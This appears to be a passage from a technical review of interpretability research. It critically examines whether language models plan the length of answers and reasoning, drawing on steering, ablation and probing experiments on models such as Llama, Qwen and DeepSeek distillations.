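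Finally, the test needs prompts that played no part in choosing the direction, layer or strength. Raj fixed all of these before turning to new questions, and the average effect barely changed, from 12.5 to 12.4 percentage points. Side effects were harder to control. Raj had selected strengths that lowered scores on three benchmarks by at most 3 percentage points, but accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among those benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average. Setting the strength to zero is also a quick check of the software, because the edited model should then reproduce the original text exactly, as it did in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*.

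### Removal tests since amnesic probing

Much of the method for testing reliance by ablation goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a study of which grammatical properties BERT, an older Google model, uses to predict words from the context on both sides.

Removing one direction was not enough, because a new probe could often find the property along another. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and continued until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer, where BERT originally predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, with the words visible to it.

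| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Removing grammatical relations did the most damage, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because it took out 738 of the model's 768 dimensions. Removing any 738 dimensions ruins the model, as the last column shows. The evidence for part of speech is much better, because removing it did harm and removing the same number of random dimensions did little. The start of a phrase was easy to read from the hidden states, yet removing it did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate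 with the damage from removal.

To check whether they had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct label back and retrained its output stage. This fully restored performance for part of speech, but performance for grammatical relations reached only 74 per cent, so the edit had removed other information too.

The method has two weaknesses for testing response plans. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild what an earlier layer has lost. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A model could likewise rebuild a length plan that was removed at one layer, and its answers would stay the same length.

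The ablation in *Steering the Language Axis* shows the opposite problem. Removing the language direction from early or middle layers of the Qwen model left its output 89 per cent Chinese. Removing it at the last layer cut this to 18 per cent, and the model mostly switched to English. The output clearly depends on the direction at the last layer, but only the conversion into token probabilities comes after that layer, so the result doesn't show where the model chose the language. Removing a length direction there might likewise only change the score of the token that ends the answer. To test for a length plan, researchers should therefore remove the direction at the prompt-end position from a middle layer and all the layers above it, so that those layers cannot easily rebuild the information. They can then leave the states at later tokens unchanged and compare the result with the effect of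 removing the same number of random directions from the same places.

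## Changing the length of ordinary answers

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses about 230 tokens on average to answer a grade-school mathematics problem from the GSM8K collection. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) made these answers shorter or longer by steering the model along a direction taken from a probe.

The probe estimates the remaining length, r = T − t, where T is the number of tokens in the whole answer and t is the number written so far. On new problems, its estimates were off by about 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. The probe is linear and takes the hidden states of all layers as input, so its weights divide into one slice per layer. To steer, the researchers took the slice w for one layer, scaled it to length 1, and added α times the result at every token the model generated.

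They did this for all 1,319 test problems at three of the model's 32 layers. They kept the prompts and random seed the same so they could compare each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same problem. The table gives the mean length in tokens and, in brackets, the percentage of answers that reached the 1,024-token limit.

| Strength α | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
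| Layer 8 | 44 (0) | 22 (0) | 145 (0.6) | 232 (0.5) | 202 (0.8) | 862 (82.5) | 1,024 (100) |
| Layer 16 | 318 (25.3) | 58 (0.2) | 166 (0) | 230 (0.5) | 798 (67.1) | 1,023 (99.9) | 1,024 (100) |
| Layer 24 | 111 (0) | 155 (0) | 213 (0.2) | 227 (0.5) | 240 (0.7) | 283 (2.1) | 741 (58.0) |

At layer 24, every increase in steering strength lengthens the answers. Merzouk and colleagues concentrate on strengths from −8 to +8, where the mean length rises from 155 to 283 tokens. They also divide each steered length by the unsteered length for the same problem, and the geometric mean of these ratios rises from 0.65 to 1.21. The geometric mean treats halving and doubling as equal and opposite changes, and a few very long answers distort it less than an ordinary mean.

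At +8, the share of answers that hit the limit was 1.6 percentage points higher than without steering. If these extra runaway answers would otherwise have been of average length, they account for about 13 of the 56 extra tokens.

Edits at the other two layers had erratic effects. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortened the answers instead of lengthening them. At layer 16, a strength of −12 should have shortened them drastically, but a quarter of the answers ran to the length limit. These layers may still be suitable places to edit, because the strengths may have been too large. Hidden states usually grow in norm from layer to layer, so a strength of 4 may be a much larger edit relative to the hidden state at layer 8 than at layer 24. Strengths of 1 or 2 might have worked. The slices also share a weakness with other probe directions, because some weights in one layer may only correct for what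 the probe picks up in another.

### What the quality checks can miss

Merzouk and colleagues checked the steered text by measuring the share of answers that reached the limit and how likely the text was under the unsteered model. They measured likelihood as the average negative log-probability per token. Without steering, this average was 0.18, which corresponds to a typical token probability of e^−0.18, or 84 per cent. With steering at layer 24, it stayed at or below 0.31 (73 per cent) for strengths between −8 and +8. At layer 8 with a strength of −12, it was 5.13 (0.6 per cent), so that text was probably nonsense.

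A likelihood score detects nonsense but can miss repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. At layer 8 and +12, every answer ran to the limit, yet the average was 0.24, slightly better than the 0.26 at layer 24 and +8. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) has a clearer example from a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers prevented the model from producing the end token, one version wrote text with a very good likelihood score, but 85 per cent of it was repetition.

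An answer can also break off early without much effect on its average likelihood. Suppose the steered model stops in the middle of a solution, where the unsteered model gives the end token a probability of one in a million. In an answer of 155 tokens, that token adds only 13.8/155, or 0.09, to the average, if it is included at all. The whole increase at −8 was 0.13, so the shorter answers could be compact solutions or truncated ones.

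Merzouk and colleagues did not measure accuracy, though it would have helped and GSM8K supplies the correct answers. Accuracy can't be taken for granted when length changes. When Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shortened GSM8K solutions in *S3-CoT* with a vector derived from written length instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model kept the same final answer at every length on only 517 of 6,838 problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did so on 4,564. Some of the disagreement may come from weaker arithmetic, but the counts are low enough that a length experiment should report accuracy.

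### How far the layer 24 result goes

The experiment is good evidence that this direction can influence length in one model on one dataset, but weaker evidence that the direction is specific to length.

Merzouk and colleagues chose the layer and the range after seeing the whole sweep. Their results remain significant after a correction for all 18 steered runs, but this does little to address the after-the-fact choice, since even the ruined runs differ significantly from the unsteered ones. The smooth response, which appeared at only one of the three layers, still needs to be confirmed. Because the sweep used the entire GSM8K test set, this would require problems from outside that set.

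The experiment also had no random direction as a control. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects, which is at least consistent with a specific direction. This is some evidence against general damage to the model. However, any vector that lowers the score of the end token when added will raise it when subtracted, so a random vector could show the same pattern. Testing random vectors would show how large their effect typically is.

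Arbitrary edits to a model's features may change the number of line breaks in its answers. *WriteSAE* (2026) amplified features associated with sentence boundaries in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. At five times their normal strength, the number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. In a dose-matched control at ten times normal strength, amplifying random features raised the number above its normal level.

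### Testing whether the model uses the estimate

Merzouk and colleagues decline to call the remaining-length estimate a plan, even though it is often more accurate than a simple countdown and rises sharply when a model writes "Wait". They point out that steering does not show that the model relies on the estimate, but that ablation and activation patching could.

For the ablation, researchers would remove the variation along d = w/‖w‖ at every generated token, from a middle layer upward, using the formula from the previous section. If the model relies on this information, the lengths of its answers should suit the problems less well. Some answers would stop too soon and others would run too long, even if the average length stayed the same. Researchers would therefore measure how far each answer's length is from the usual length for that problem. Repeated unsteered answers to one problem already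 differ from their median by 30 to 35 tokens on average, so the ablation has to cause more variation than that, and more than removing a random direction does.

For the patch, researchers would transfer only the part of a donor state that lies along d:

h′ = h + ((h_donor − h)·d)d

Suppose the model has just finished a sentence with about 60 tokens left in its answer, and the donor activation comes from the end of a sentence in another answer with 160 tokens left. If the model uses its estimate of the remaining length to decide when to stop, the patch should make the answer about 100 tokens longer, and the reverse patch should shorten the other answer by about as much. This natural-scale edit tests a numerical prediction that an unrelated disturbance is unlikely to match. If the patch fails, researchers may have to patch several tokens at once, since the model can still use attention to get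 the old estimate from earlier tokens.

An experiment on much simpler networks shows what a successful intervention on length would look like. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which carry all information from earlier steps in a single hidden state, to repeat a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. Dräger learned from one set of sequences how the hidden state changes when one fewer copy remains, then applied that change once, at the boundary between two copies, as the networks repeated new sequences. In 94.4 per cent of cases, the networks stopped one copy early and got every symbol right.

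The control shows why length and content need separate scores. When Dräger shuffled the examples used to learn the change, the networks still stopped at the intended step 46 per cent of the time, but the symbols they produced were no more accurate than guesses. Someone scoring only the length would have counted nearly half of these outputs as successes.

In a second type of network, Dräger added a fixed direction once, at the first output step, to request a different number of copies. This single edit made the network stop at the requested point in 91 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for a random direction of the same size.

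### Scaling units that track position

In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried a version of an edit at the first output token, but it did not work. They could control length only by editing throughout the response.

They studied one-sentence summaries, mainly with Llama-2-13B-Chat, an older Meta model. The second layer's attention outputs 5,120 numbers, and they picked the few that best predicted how many tokens the model had already written. They then multiplied these by factors from −10 to 10. Negative factors generally lengthened the summaries and positive ones shortened them. In one example, a seven-word summary shrank to six words at a factor of 10 and grew to 19 at −10, enough to include nearly all of the source sentence. Scaling the numbers that were worst at predicting the token count changed almost nothing.

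Raters found little loss of quality when the factor was 10, scoring informativeness at 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.70 without scaling. But a factor of −10, which was supposed to lengthen summaries, sometimes ruined them. It reduced one nine-word summary to the single letter "S." Length varied proportionally more in the seven-word example than it did on average on GSM8K, but cutting a word from a summary does much less harm than cutting a step from a calculation. For people who only want a different length, asking for it is probably better than steering. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), which steered other properties of summaries, found that prompting preserved their quality much better than steering did.

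The result is also weaker evidence for a length plan than it first appears, because Moon and colleagues looked for the number of tokens already written, not the number still to come. A model that has to write nine words must track its position, and disturbing this count will make it stop at the wrong time. In line with this, positive factors shortened the original model's summaries only when the prompt stated the length of the source and how many tokens to keep and delete. In models with grouped-query attention, a newer design in which attention heads share some of their computation, the edit controlled length only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on summaries.

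### A suppressed ending or more content

A steered answer can be longer because the model writes more content before it finishes, or because the edit lowers the probability of the end token and the model carries on after it has finished. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, it stops when Dräger's end-token margin becomes positive:

m = z_end − max z_other

Here z_end is the score of the end token and max z_other is the highest score among the other tokens. An edit that lowers m slightly may leave the text unchanged until the point where the answer would normally end.

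*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives, for a simplified model, how such an effect grows. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here α is the steering strength, and M is positive for tokens that the vector favours and negative for those it disfavours. Suppose a strength of 1 halves the end token's probability before rescaling and leaves the other tokens unchanged. A 90 per cent chance of stopping then falls to 82 per cent at a strength of 1, 69 per cent at 2 and 36 per cent at 4. Length would therefore increase slowly at first and then sharply, much as it did at layer 24 between +8 and +12, though other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

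Even without steering, models can keep writing after they have covered everything relevant. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes image-captioning models that do this after training on long captions, partly because the end token has become less likely.

Multiplying the steering vector by the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores gives a quick check of whether the vector directly lowers the end token's score. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a measure based on this kind of projection predicted well which concepts a vector could steer, so a direct effect on the end token is a plausible reason for a length vector to work. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B the check is only a rough guide, because later layers can still transform the edit.

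The text itself gives better evidence:

| Measurement | If the edit suppresses the end token | If the edit adds content |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the usual ending | Almost the same as without steering | Different from early on |
| Where the extra tokens are in a GSM8K answer | After the final result | Before it, as additional steps or explanation |
| Repetition | Often rises | Stays about the same |
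| Length after restoring the unedited end-token score | Returns to normal | Stays longer |

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measures repetition as the share of the text taken up by its dominant repeated phrase. If a ten-token phrase occurs twelve times in a 300-token answer, this share is 40 per cent.

The last row of the table requires an additional run. At each step, researchers compute the token scores for the same text with and without the edit. They take the end token's score from the unedited model and all the others from the edited one, then sample the next token. A second run takes only the end token's score from the edited model, which shows how much the edit can change the length through that score alone. The same two runs can help show whether an edit that shortens answers raises the end token's score too early or makes the solution more concise.

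A real length plan must eventually affect the end token, so finding that effect doesn't rule out a plan. But if the model also uses the plan to pace its text, the edit should still change the opening when researchers restore the end token's unedited score.

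## Changing how long a reasoning model thinks

A reasoning model writes out its working between a start-of-thinking token and an end-of-thinking token, then gives its answer. This thinking is usually much longer than the answer, and it gets longer as problems get harder. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that these models plan the length of their thinking before they begin it. They mainly tested models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 by training smaller models on R1's output.

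### A vector made from easy and hard problems

Sheng and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the start-of-thinking token for problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. At the best layers, a linear probe predicted the number of thinking tokens with a correlation above 0.8 in every model. This shows that the hidden states contain information about how long the model will think, so they next used steering to test whether the model uses that information.

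Let μ₁ be the average state before problems of level 1, and μᵢ the average for level i. Subtracting one from the other gives four vectors:

rᵢ = μᵢ − μ₁, for i = 2, 3, 4 and 5

At the layer where the vectors agreed most, their cosine similarities were around 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The vectors also got longer as difficulty increased, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking tokens. Sheng and colleagues infer that the models use a single direction, and that the distance along it sets how long a model thinks.

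The four vectors agree partly because they all subtract the same average. If the five averages were equally far from one another, any two of the vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A value of 0.99 is far higher, so the averages may well lie close to a line, but the same value could arise if the level 1 average were far from the other four. Comparing μ₃ − μ₂ with μ₅ − μ₄, which have no average in common, would be a stricter check.

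Sheng and colleagues steered the models by averaging the four vectors at each layer to get r, then adding αr at every layer and token, with α between −0.2 and 0.2. The table shows the results for two of the distilled models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each cell gives the mean number of thinking tokens and, in brackets, the accuracy in per cent.

| Strength α | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
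|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1,022 (5.7) | 5,251 (22.3) | 6,998 (33.9) | 7,876 (40.2) | 8,380 (40.3) |
| 14 billion parameters | 886 (15.4) | 3,910 (23.2) | 6,366 (50.8) | 5,927 (51.6) | 5,137 (50.2) |

The 7-billion-parameter model fits the claim well, since its thinking gets longer with every step in the table. But at −0.2 its accuracy is 5.7 per cent, while guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so the edit did more than shorten its thinking.

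The 14-billion-parameter model wrote less under both positive and negative steering. It did the same when writing code, where its thinking fell from 7,299 tokens without steering to 6,494 at +0.2. But when it had to predict what code would output, positive steering lengthened its thinking from 1,428 to 2,198 tokens. Whether positive steering lengthens or shortens thinking therefore depends on the task, even within one model. Sheng and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and a single direction that sets the length of thinking shouldn't produce it.

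The gains in accuracy from longer thinking are mostly small. The 7-billion-parameter model's largest gain in mathematics was on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, where its score rose from 50.4 to 55.0 per cent, or 11 more correct answers in 240 attempts at 30 problems. On the code-prediction task, steering the smallest model to think less raised its score from 8.7 to 26.3 per cent, because its overlong responses tended to stop following the instructions or hit the token limit.

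The edits are also larger than their nominal strengths suggest, because each layer passes on what it receives and the edits accumulate. At a strength of 0.2, nominally a fifth of the gap between easy and hard problems, the edits in a model with 28 layers, such as the 7-billion-parameter one, may add up to more than the whole gap by the top layer, so they shouldn't be treated as natural-scale edits.

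### Multiplying the score of the end-of-thinking token

To learn how the vector changes the length of thinking, Sheng and colleagues next examined the logit of the end-of-thinking token, the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability. Negative steering raised this logit and positive steering lowered it. Steering changed it much more than it changed the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole response.

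This might be the vector's only effect. To test that, they left the hidden states unchanged and multiplied the logit by 2 or 0.8 while the models worked through the 500 problems of MATH-500, a standard selection from MATH. Each cell shows thinking tokens plus answer tokens, with the accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Logit unchanged | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 4,317 + 372 (82.8) | 4,446 + 377 (82.0) | 16,159 + 2 (0.2) |
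| Distilled, 7 billion | 3,393 + 386 (92.2) | 1,013 + 5,795 (56.2) | 11,309 + 2 (0.0) |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 3,149 + 392 (93.4) | 3,267 + 387 (94.4) | 15,914 + 2 (0.2) |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 3,029 + 396 (94.1) | 3,038 + 394 (95.1) | 6,963 + 2 (0.0) |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 3,690 + 436 (95.9) | 3,624 + 423 (95.5) | 16,256 + 1 (0.0) |

Doubling the logit barely affected four of the models but severely disrupted the fifth, and multiplying it by 0.8 severely disrupted all five. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the change in the logit under steering results from planning rather than causing it.

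The control is too crude to support this. The odds of one token against another depend on the difference between their logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, but the effect of multiplying one logit depends on where zero happens to be. Doubling a logit of 20 multiplies the token's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, while doubling a logit of −5 divides them by e⁵, or about 148. The same factor can therefore make the model more likely to stop at one token and less likely to stop at the next, by very different amounts. Steering may not have this inconsistent effect, so the failure of this control is little evidence about whether a sensible change to the logit would work.

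A fairer control would measure how much steering shifts the logit on average and add that amount directly to the logit while the model thinks. Researchers could also restore the unedited logit while steering, as in the test from the previous section. But even if the change in the logit turned out to be only a result, planning need not have caused it, because any edit to the hidden states that makes a model stop earlier will change this logit.

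There is some evidence that steering changes more than the stopping point. When doubling the logit made the 7-billion-parameter model stop thinking early, its answer became 15 times as long, probably because it continued reasoning in the answer, and its whole response grew from 3,779 to 6,809 tokens. Steering, by contrast, left the answer's length largely unchanged. In one published example, the 32-billion-parameter model was asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 100. Without steering, it used 2,253 tokens to group the numbers in pairs and then try several other methods, getting −50 every time. With steering, it grouped them in pairs once and stopped. The wording already differed in the first sentence, which a change in the stopping point alone would not explain.

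Sheng and colleagues also report that positive steering raises the logits of words such as "Wait", with which a model often starts to recheck its work. They take this as a sign that the control "is not superficial". But the increase for "Wait" at the highest strength was less than one ten-millionth, which would have no noticeable effect on the text. Measuring these words at the ends of paragraphs, where rechecks usually begin, would be a better test of whether the vector encourages rechecking.

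### Was the length set in advance?

The vector comes from states before the thinking starts, but Sheng and colleagues added it at every token the model generated. An edit applied throughout generation doesn't show when the model would normally decide how long to think. Testing whether it decides before it starts thinking would require editing the start-of-thinking token alone, an approach that a later section discusses.

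The vector may represent difficulty rather than length, because it contrasts hard problems with easy ones. If a model represents a problem as hard, this could make each step less certain, so that the model tries more approaches and rechecks more often. Its thinking would then get longer without any representation of length. The probe may also be detecting difficulty, which alone could predict much of the variation in length.

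To separate the two, researchers could build the vector from problems at one difficulty level, using groups with unusually long and unusually short thinking that are matched for topic. They could also compare repeated attempts at one problem. Sheng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question, all from the same state at the start-of-thinking token. Any differences in length among those eight must arise later, which limits how much of the length a plan at that token could determine.

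As further evidence, Sheng and colleagues multiplied the vector by the weights of their length probe and usually got a positive number of tokens. This result is almost inevitable, because they had trained the probe on problems where harder ones led to longer thinking, so moving from easy to hard should raise its prediction. Their formula also adds the probe's constant term, which should cancel out when the input is a difference between two states.

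The experiment therefore suggests that the vector influences the length of thinking in most of the models and tasks. Sheng and colleagues did not compare the vector with random directions. They also did not ablate it, so they did not test whether the models rely on it.

### Vectors from long and short reasoning

Other researchers have shortened reasoning with vectors that do not involve difficulty. Most wanted to save computing time and made no claim about plans, but their methods help show what a vector can change when it changes length.

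Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, took 50 problems and paired a model's own wordy solution to each with a concise one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had the model read both solutions and recorded its internal state at the last token of each. They subtracted the average wordy state from the average concise state to get a steering vector, which they added to the model's state at every generated token. Across models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the number of tokens by 34 to 67 per cent on MATH-500 and GSM8K without lowering accuracy.

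The vector probably represents a style rather than how much the model still has to write, because about equally little is left to write at the end of a solution, whether it is wordy or concise. In one of the published pairs, both solutions add three polynomials. The wordy one spells out each addition in English and then rechecks every coefficient, taking 603 tokens, while the concise one gives the sums in 251. A vector from such pairs could shorten each step, reduce rechecking, or both.

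Du and colleagues took their vector from the end of prompts that differed only in an added request for long or short reasoning. Weak edits left the length almost unchanged, strong ones made the models repeat themselves, and the useful range differed between models. Du and colleagues used the steered solutions only as training data, so their reductions in length come from fine-tuned models that ran without steering. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter R1 model used 34 per cent fewer tokens on MATH problems, and its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 92.0 per cent.

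*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) used a direction that separates fast from slow thinking. Subtracting it, which slows the models down, raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on average. Adding it shortened the thinking and kept accuracy 8 to 11 points higher than cutting the thinking off early did. In *FR-Ponder*, described in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), He and Tang derived a vector by contrasting prompts for step-by-step reasoning with prompts for a direct answer, and trained a small controller to apply it. They reported 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens and accuracy gains of up to 10 per cent.

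*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) derived a vector from one pair of examples, a long piece of reasoning and a short one. The vector could lengthen or shorten a model's thinking while maintaining accuracy. Needing only one pair is convenient for users but unhelpful for interpretation, because the two pieces differ in many ways besides length.

### Vectors that reduce rechecking

After a reasoning model has found an answer, it often checks it, tries another method, and checks again. Suppose that when the model first reaches the answer, and again after each check, there is an 80 per cent chance that it starts a new check, and that each check takes 150 tokens. It will make 0.8/0.2 = 4 checks on average, which adds 600 tokens. An edit that lowers the chance to 60 per cent reduces this to 1.5 checks and 225 tokens. The response gets much shorter even though nothing in the model represents its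 length.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a vector to shorten a model's thinking in *SEAL*. They split the thinking into paragraphs and used keywords to find those that recheck earlier work ("Wait") or switch to another approach ("Alternatively"). They took the model's states at the paragraph breaks and subtracted the average for these two kinds of paragraph from the average for ordinary steps. Adding this vector at each paragraph break cut the number of tokens by 12 to 50 per cent, depending on the model and task.

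They also compared the vector with a more sensible logit control than Sheng and colleagues used, subtracting a fixed amount from the logits of words like "wait" and "alternatively" instead of multiplying them. On MATH-500, this cut a distilled 7-billion-parameter model from 3,389 tokens to 2,807, compared with 2,661 for the vector. But with those words suppressed, the model more often expressed the same reasoning steps in other words, such as "let me double-check". The vector reduced these phrases too, so it appears to affect how often the model takes such steps as well as how it words them.

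The accuracy gains in *SEAL* depend heavily on how the model picks its tokens. When the smallest model always picked the most probable token, steering raised its score on MATH-500 from 67.0 to 78.0 per cent. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it scored 79.9 per cent without steering and 81.6 per cent with it. Much of the 11-point gain probably came from freeing the model from endless loops, which are more common when it always picks the most probable token.

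Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also target excessive checking in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, and report that a single direction captures the tendency. They restrict the edit to a small set of directions in which the model's states vary, which adds less noise and makes side effects less likely. But the edit still targets checking, so it provides no stronger evidence that the model has a plan for length.

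In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran the most thoroughly controlled of these experiments, using Qwen3-1.7B. His method uses one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. He took 35 places in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to recheck something. In each description, he replaced the prediction of what would come next with a prediction that the solution would continue without a recheck. He used the average change in the reconstructed state as the steering vector, which he added at paragraph breaks from the 256th token onward.

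The vector removed about 90 per cent of the paragraphs that open with words of doubt. On the full GSM8K test, it reduced token use by 45.8 per cent and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Three random vectors of the same size either left response length unchanged or increased it. Reversing the vector at a quarter of the strength increased the number of paragraphs that open with doubt from about 29 to 53 per response and made responses 35 per cent longer.

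Vitenko also checked whether the edits had lasting effects by rerunning 789 steered answers with and without them. Earlier edits barely affected later tokens, with 99.1 per cent of the probabilities changing by less than 20 per cent. If the vector had rewritten a stored plan for the length, its effect should have carried over to later tokens. The result fits better with a vector that lowers the chance of a recheck each time the model reaches a paragraph break.

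However, this vector must do more than remove paragraphs of doubt. In a smaller test on 150 questions, Vitenko compared it with a second vector, the difference of means between states before ordinary paragraphs and states before "Wait". Both removed about 90 per cent of the paragraphs of doubt, but the first shortened the median length of thinking by 55 per cent and the second by only 27 per cent. The first may also have made the ordinary steps shorter or suppressed rechecks that don't contain any of the telltale words.

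The methods are hard to rank because they were tried on different models. The table shows one result on MATH problems for each method, including one from a Llama model that Sheng and colleagues steered at a strength of −0.02.

| Source | What the vector contrasts | Model | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy (points) | What it probably changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard and easy problems | Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 12 | −7.6 | Response to difficulty |
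| Azizi and colleagues | Concise and wordy solutions | QwQ-32B | 51 | +0.4 | Style, including rechecking |
| Du and colleagues | Requests for long and short reasoning | Distilled Qwen, 7 billion, after fine-tuning | 34 | −0.3 | Response to the request |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary steps and rechecks | Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 19 | +1.6 | Rate of rechecking |
| Vitenko | Descriptions with and without a coming recheck | Qwen3-1.7B | 31 | −3.1 | Rate of rechecking, and something more |

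When Vitenko ran the *SEAL* method on Qwen3-1.7B with 400 MATH problems, it cut token use by 19 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so the gains that Chen and colleagues found may not extend to other models. By comparison, a plain request to be concise cut token use by 35 per cent on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy.

Accuracy falls most on hard problems. Vitenko's vector lowered it by 8.2 points on the most difficult level of MATH-500. On competition problems it lowered accuracy by 7 points and cut token use by only 14 per cent, and the model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of attempts. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that a fixed push away from overthinking can lead to too little thinking. However, in 1,000 attempts at MATH problems, only 1.8 per cent of episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one. Vitenko trained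 a probe to predict these helpful episodes and skipped the edit when the probe predicted one, but this preserved no more accuracy than skipping edits at random.

### Telling a length estimate from a habit

One method does target something like an estimate of length. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, describes the "thinking progress vector" proposed in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*. In that paper, Eisenstadt and colleagues found that models track how far they have got in their reasoning, and used this to control its length. If a model has written 1,000 tokens and represents itself as 40 per cent done, the implied total is 2,500. Pushing the representation to 50 per cent would lower that total to 2,000. But the model may instead represent progress only as having found an answer. Pushing that representation forward would then make the model finish sooner, even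 if it had no estimate of the total.

Researchers can start to separate these possibilities by dividing the thinking at the point where the model first states its final answer. A vector that only reduces rechecking of the answer should mostly shorten the thinking after this point, and hardly affect responses that contain no rechecks without the vector. If the model uses an estimate of total length to pace its reasoning, changing that estimate should also alter the thinking before the first answer, for example by making the model combine steps.

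It isn't enough to steer against rechecking and then see whether a probe for the remaining length gives a lower number. Merzouk and colleagues found that such an estimate rises sharply when the model writes "Wait", so it may simply follow the habit. A better test is to take the rechecking out of the length vector before steering. If v is the length vector and d is the rechecking direction at the same layer, scaled to length 1, the remaining vector is

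v′ = v − (v·d)d

Researchers would then steer with v′ and count the rechecks in the text, since the rechecking habit may involve directions other than d. If Sheng and colleagues' vector still shortened the thinking while rechecks per 1,000 tokens stayed the same, it would have to work through something else, possibly a length estimate. If the shortening disappeared, the vector probably works mainly by changing how often the model rechecks its work.

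## Imposing format, length and word choice with vectors taken from instructions

Adding "in valid JSON" to a request changes a model's hidden states before it writes anything. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, turned this change into a steering vector and used it in place of the written instruction. Their method has five steps:

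1. Take a request, such as one for facts about Lionel Messi, and write a second version that adds the instruction.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the hidden state at the prompt-end position, h without the instruction and h⁺ with it.
3. Average the difference h⁺ − h over many requests and scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction u.
4. Choose a layer by testing the edit on separate prompts.
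5. Give the model a new request without the instruction, and add cu to the hidden state at every token in that layer.

Both halves of each pair contain the same request, so the topic largely cancels out in this difference of means. However, only one half contains an instruction, so u may also represent the presence of an instruction in general.

For format, the strength c depends on the state being edited:

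c = z̄ − h·u

z̄ is the average of h⁺·u over the prompts with the instruction. If z̄ is 30 and the current state's component along u is 12, the edit adds 18; if the component is already 30, it adds nothing. Stolfo and colleagues set c by hand for length, and for words they tried several values near the one given by the formula.

To choose the layer, they used GPT-2 to score how predictable the steered text was, since very predictable text is often repetitive. They rejected any layer that produced even one very predictable text, then chose the remaining layer with the best compliance. If no layer improved compliance, they left the model unsteered.

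### Format: highlighting is easier than JSON

The format tests used 163 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Without the instruction, the models complied by accident about 10 per cent of the time, for example by using no commas. With the vector, they complied about 30 per cent of the time. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reran the method with the original code. The table shows the percentage of answers that complied in this rerun, averaged over types of instruction, with an AI judge's coherence score out of 100 in brackets.

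| Model | Neither | Vector only | Written instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 (92.4) | 29.0 (86.5) | 72.5 (84.6) | 81.7 (79.3) |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.6 (94.3) | 39.1 (88.8) | 66.8 (88.6) | 79.0 (84.0) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 (90.5) | 19.8 (89.8) | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.5 (80.6) |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 11.4 (96.6) | 30.8 (96.1) | 85.7 (94.8) | 88.7 (94.6) |

In Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma, the vector reduced coherence nearly as much as the written instruction did but produced far less compliance. Adding the vector to the written instruction helped these two models most.

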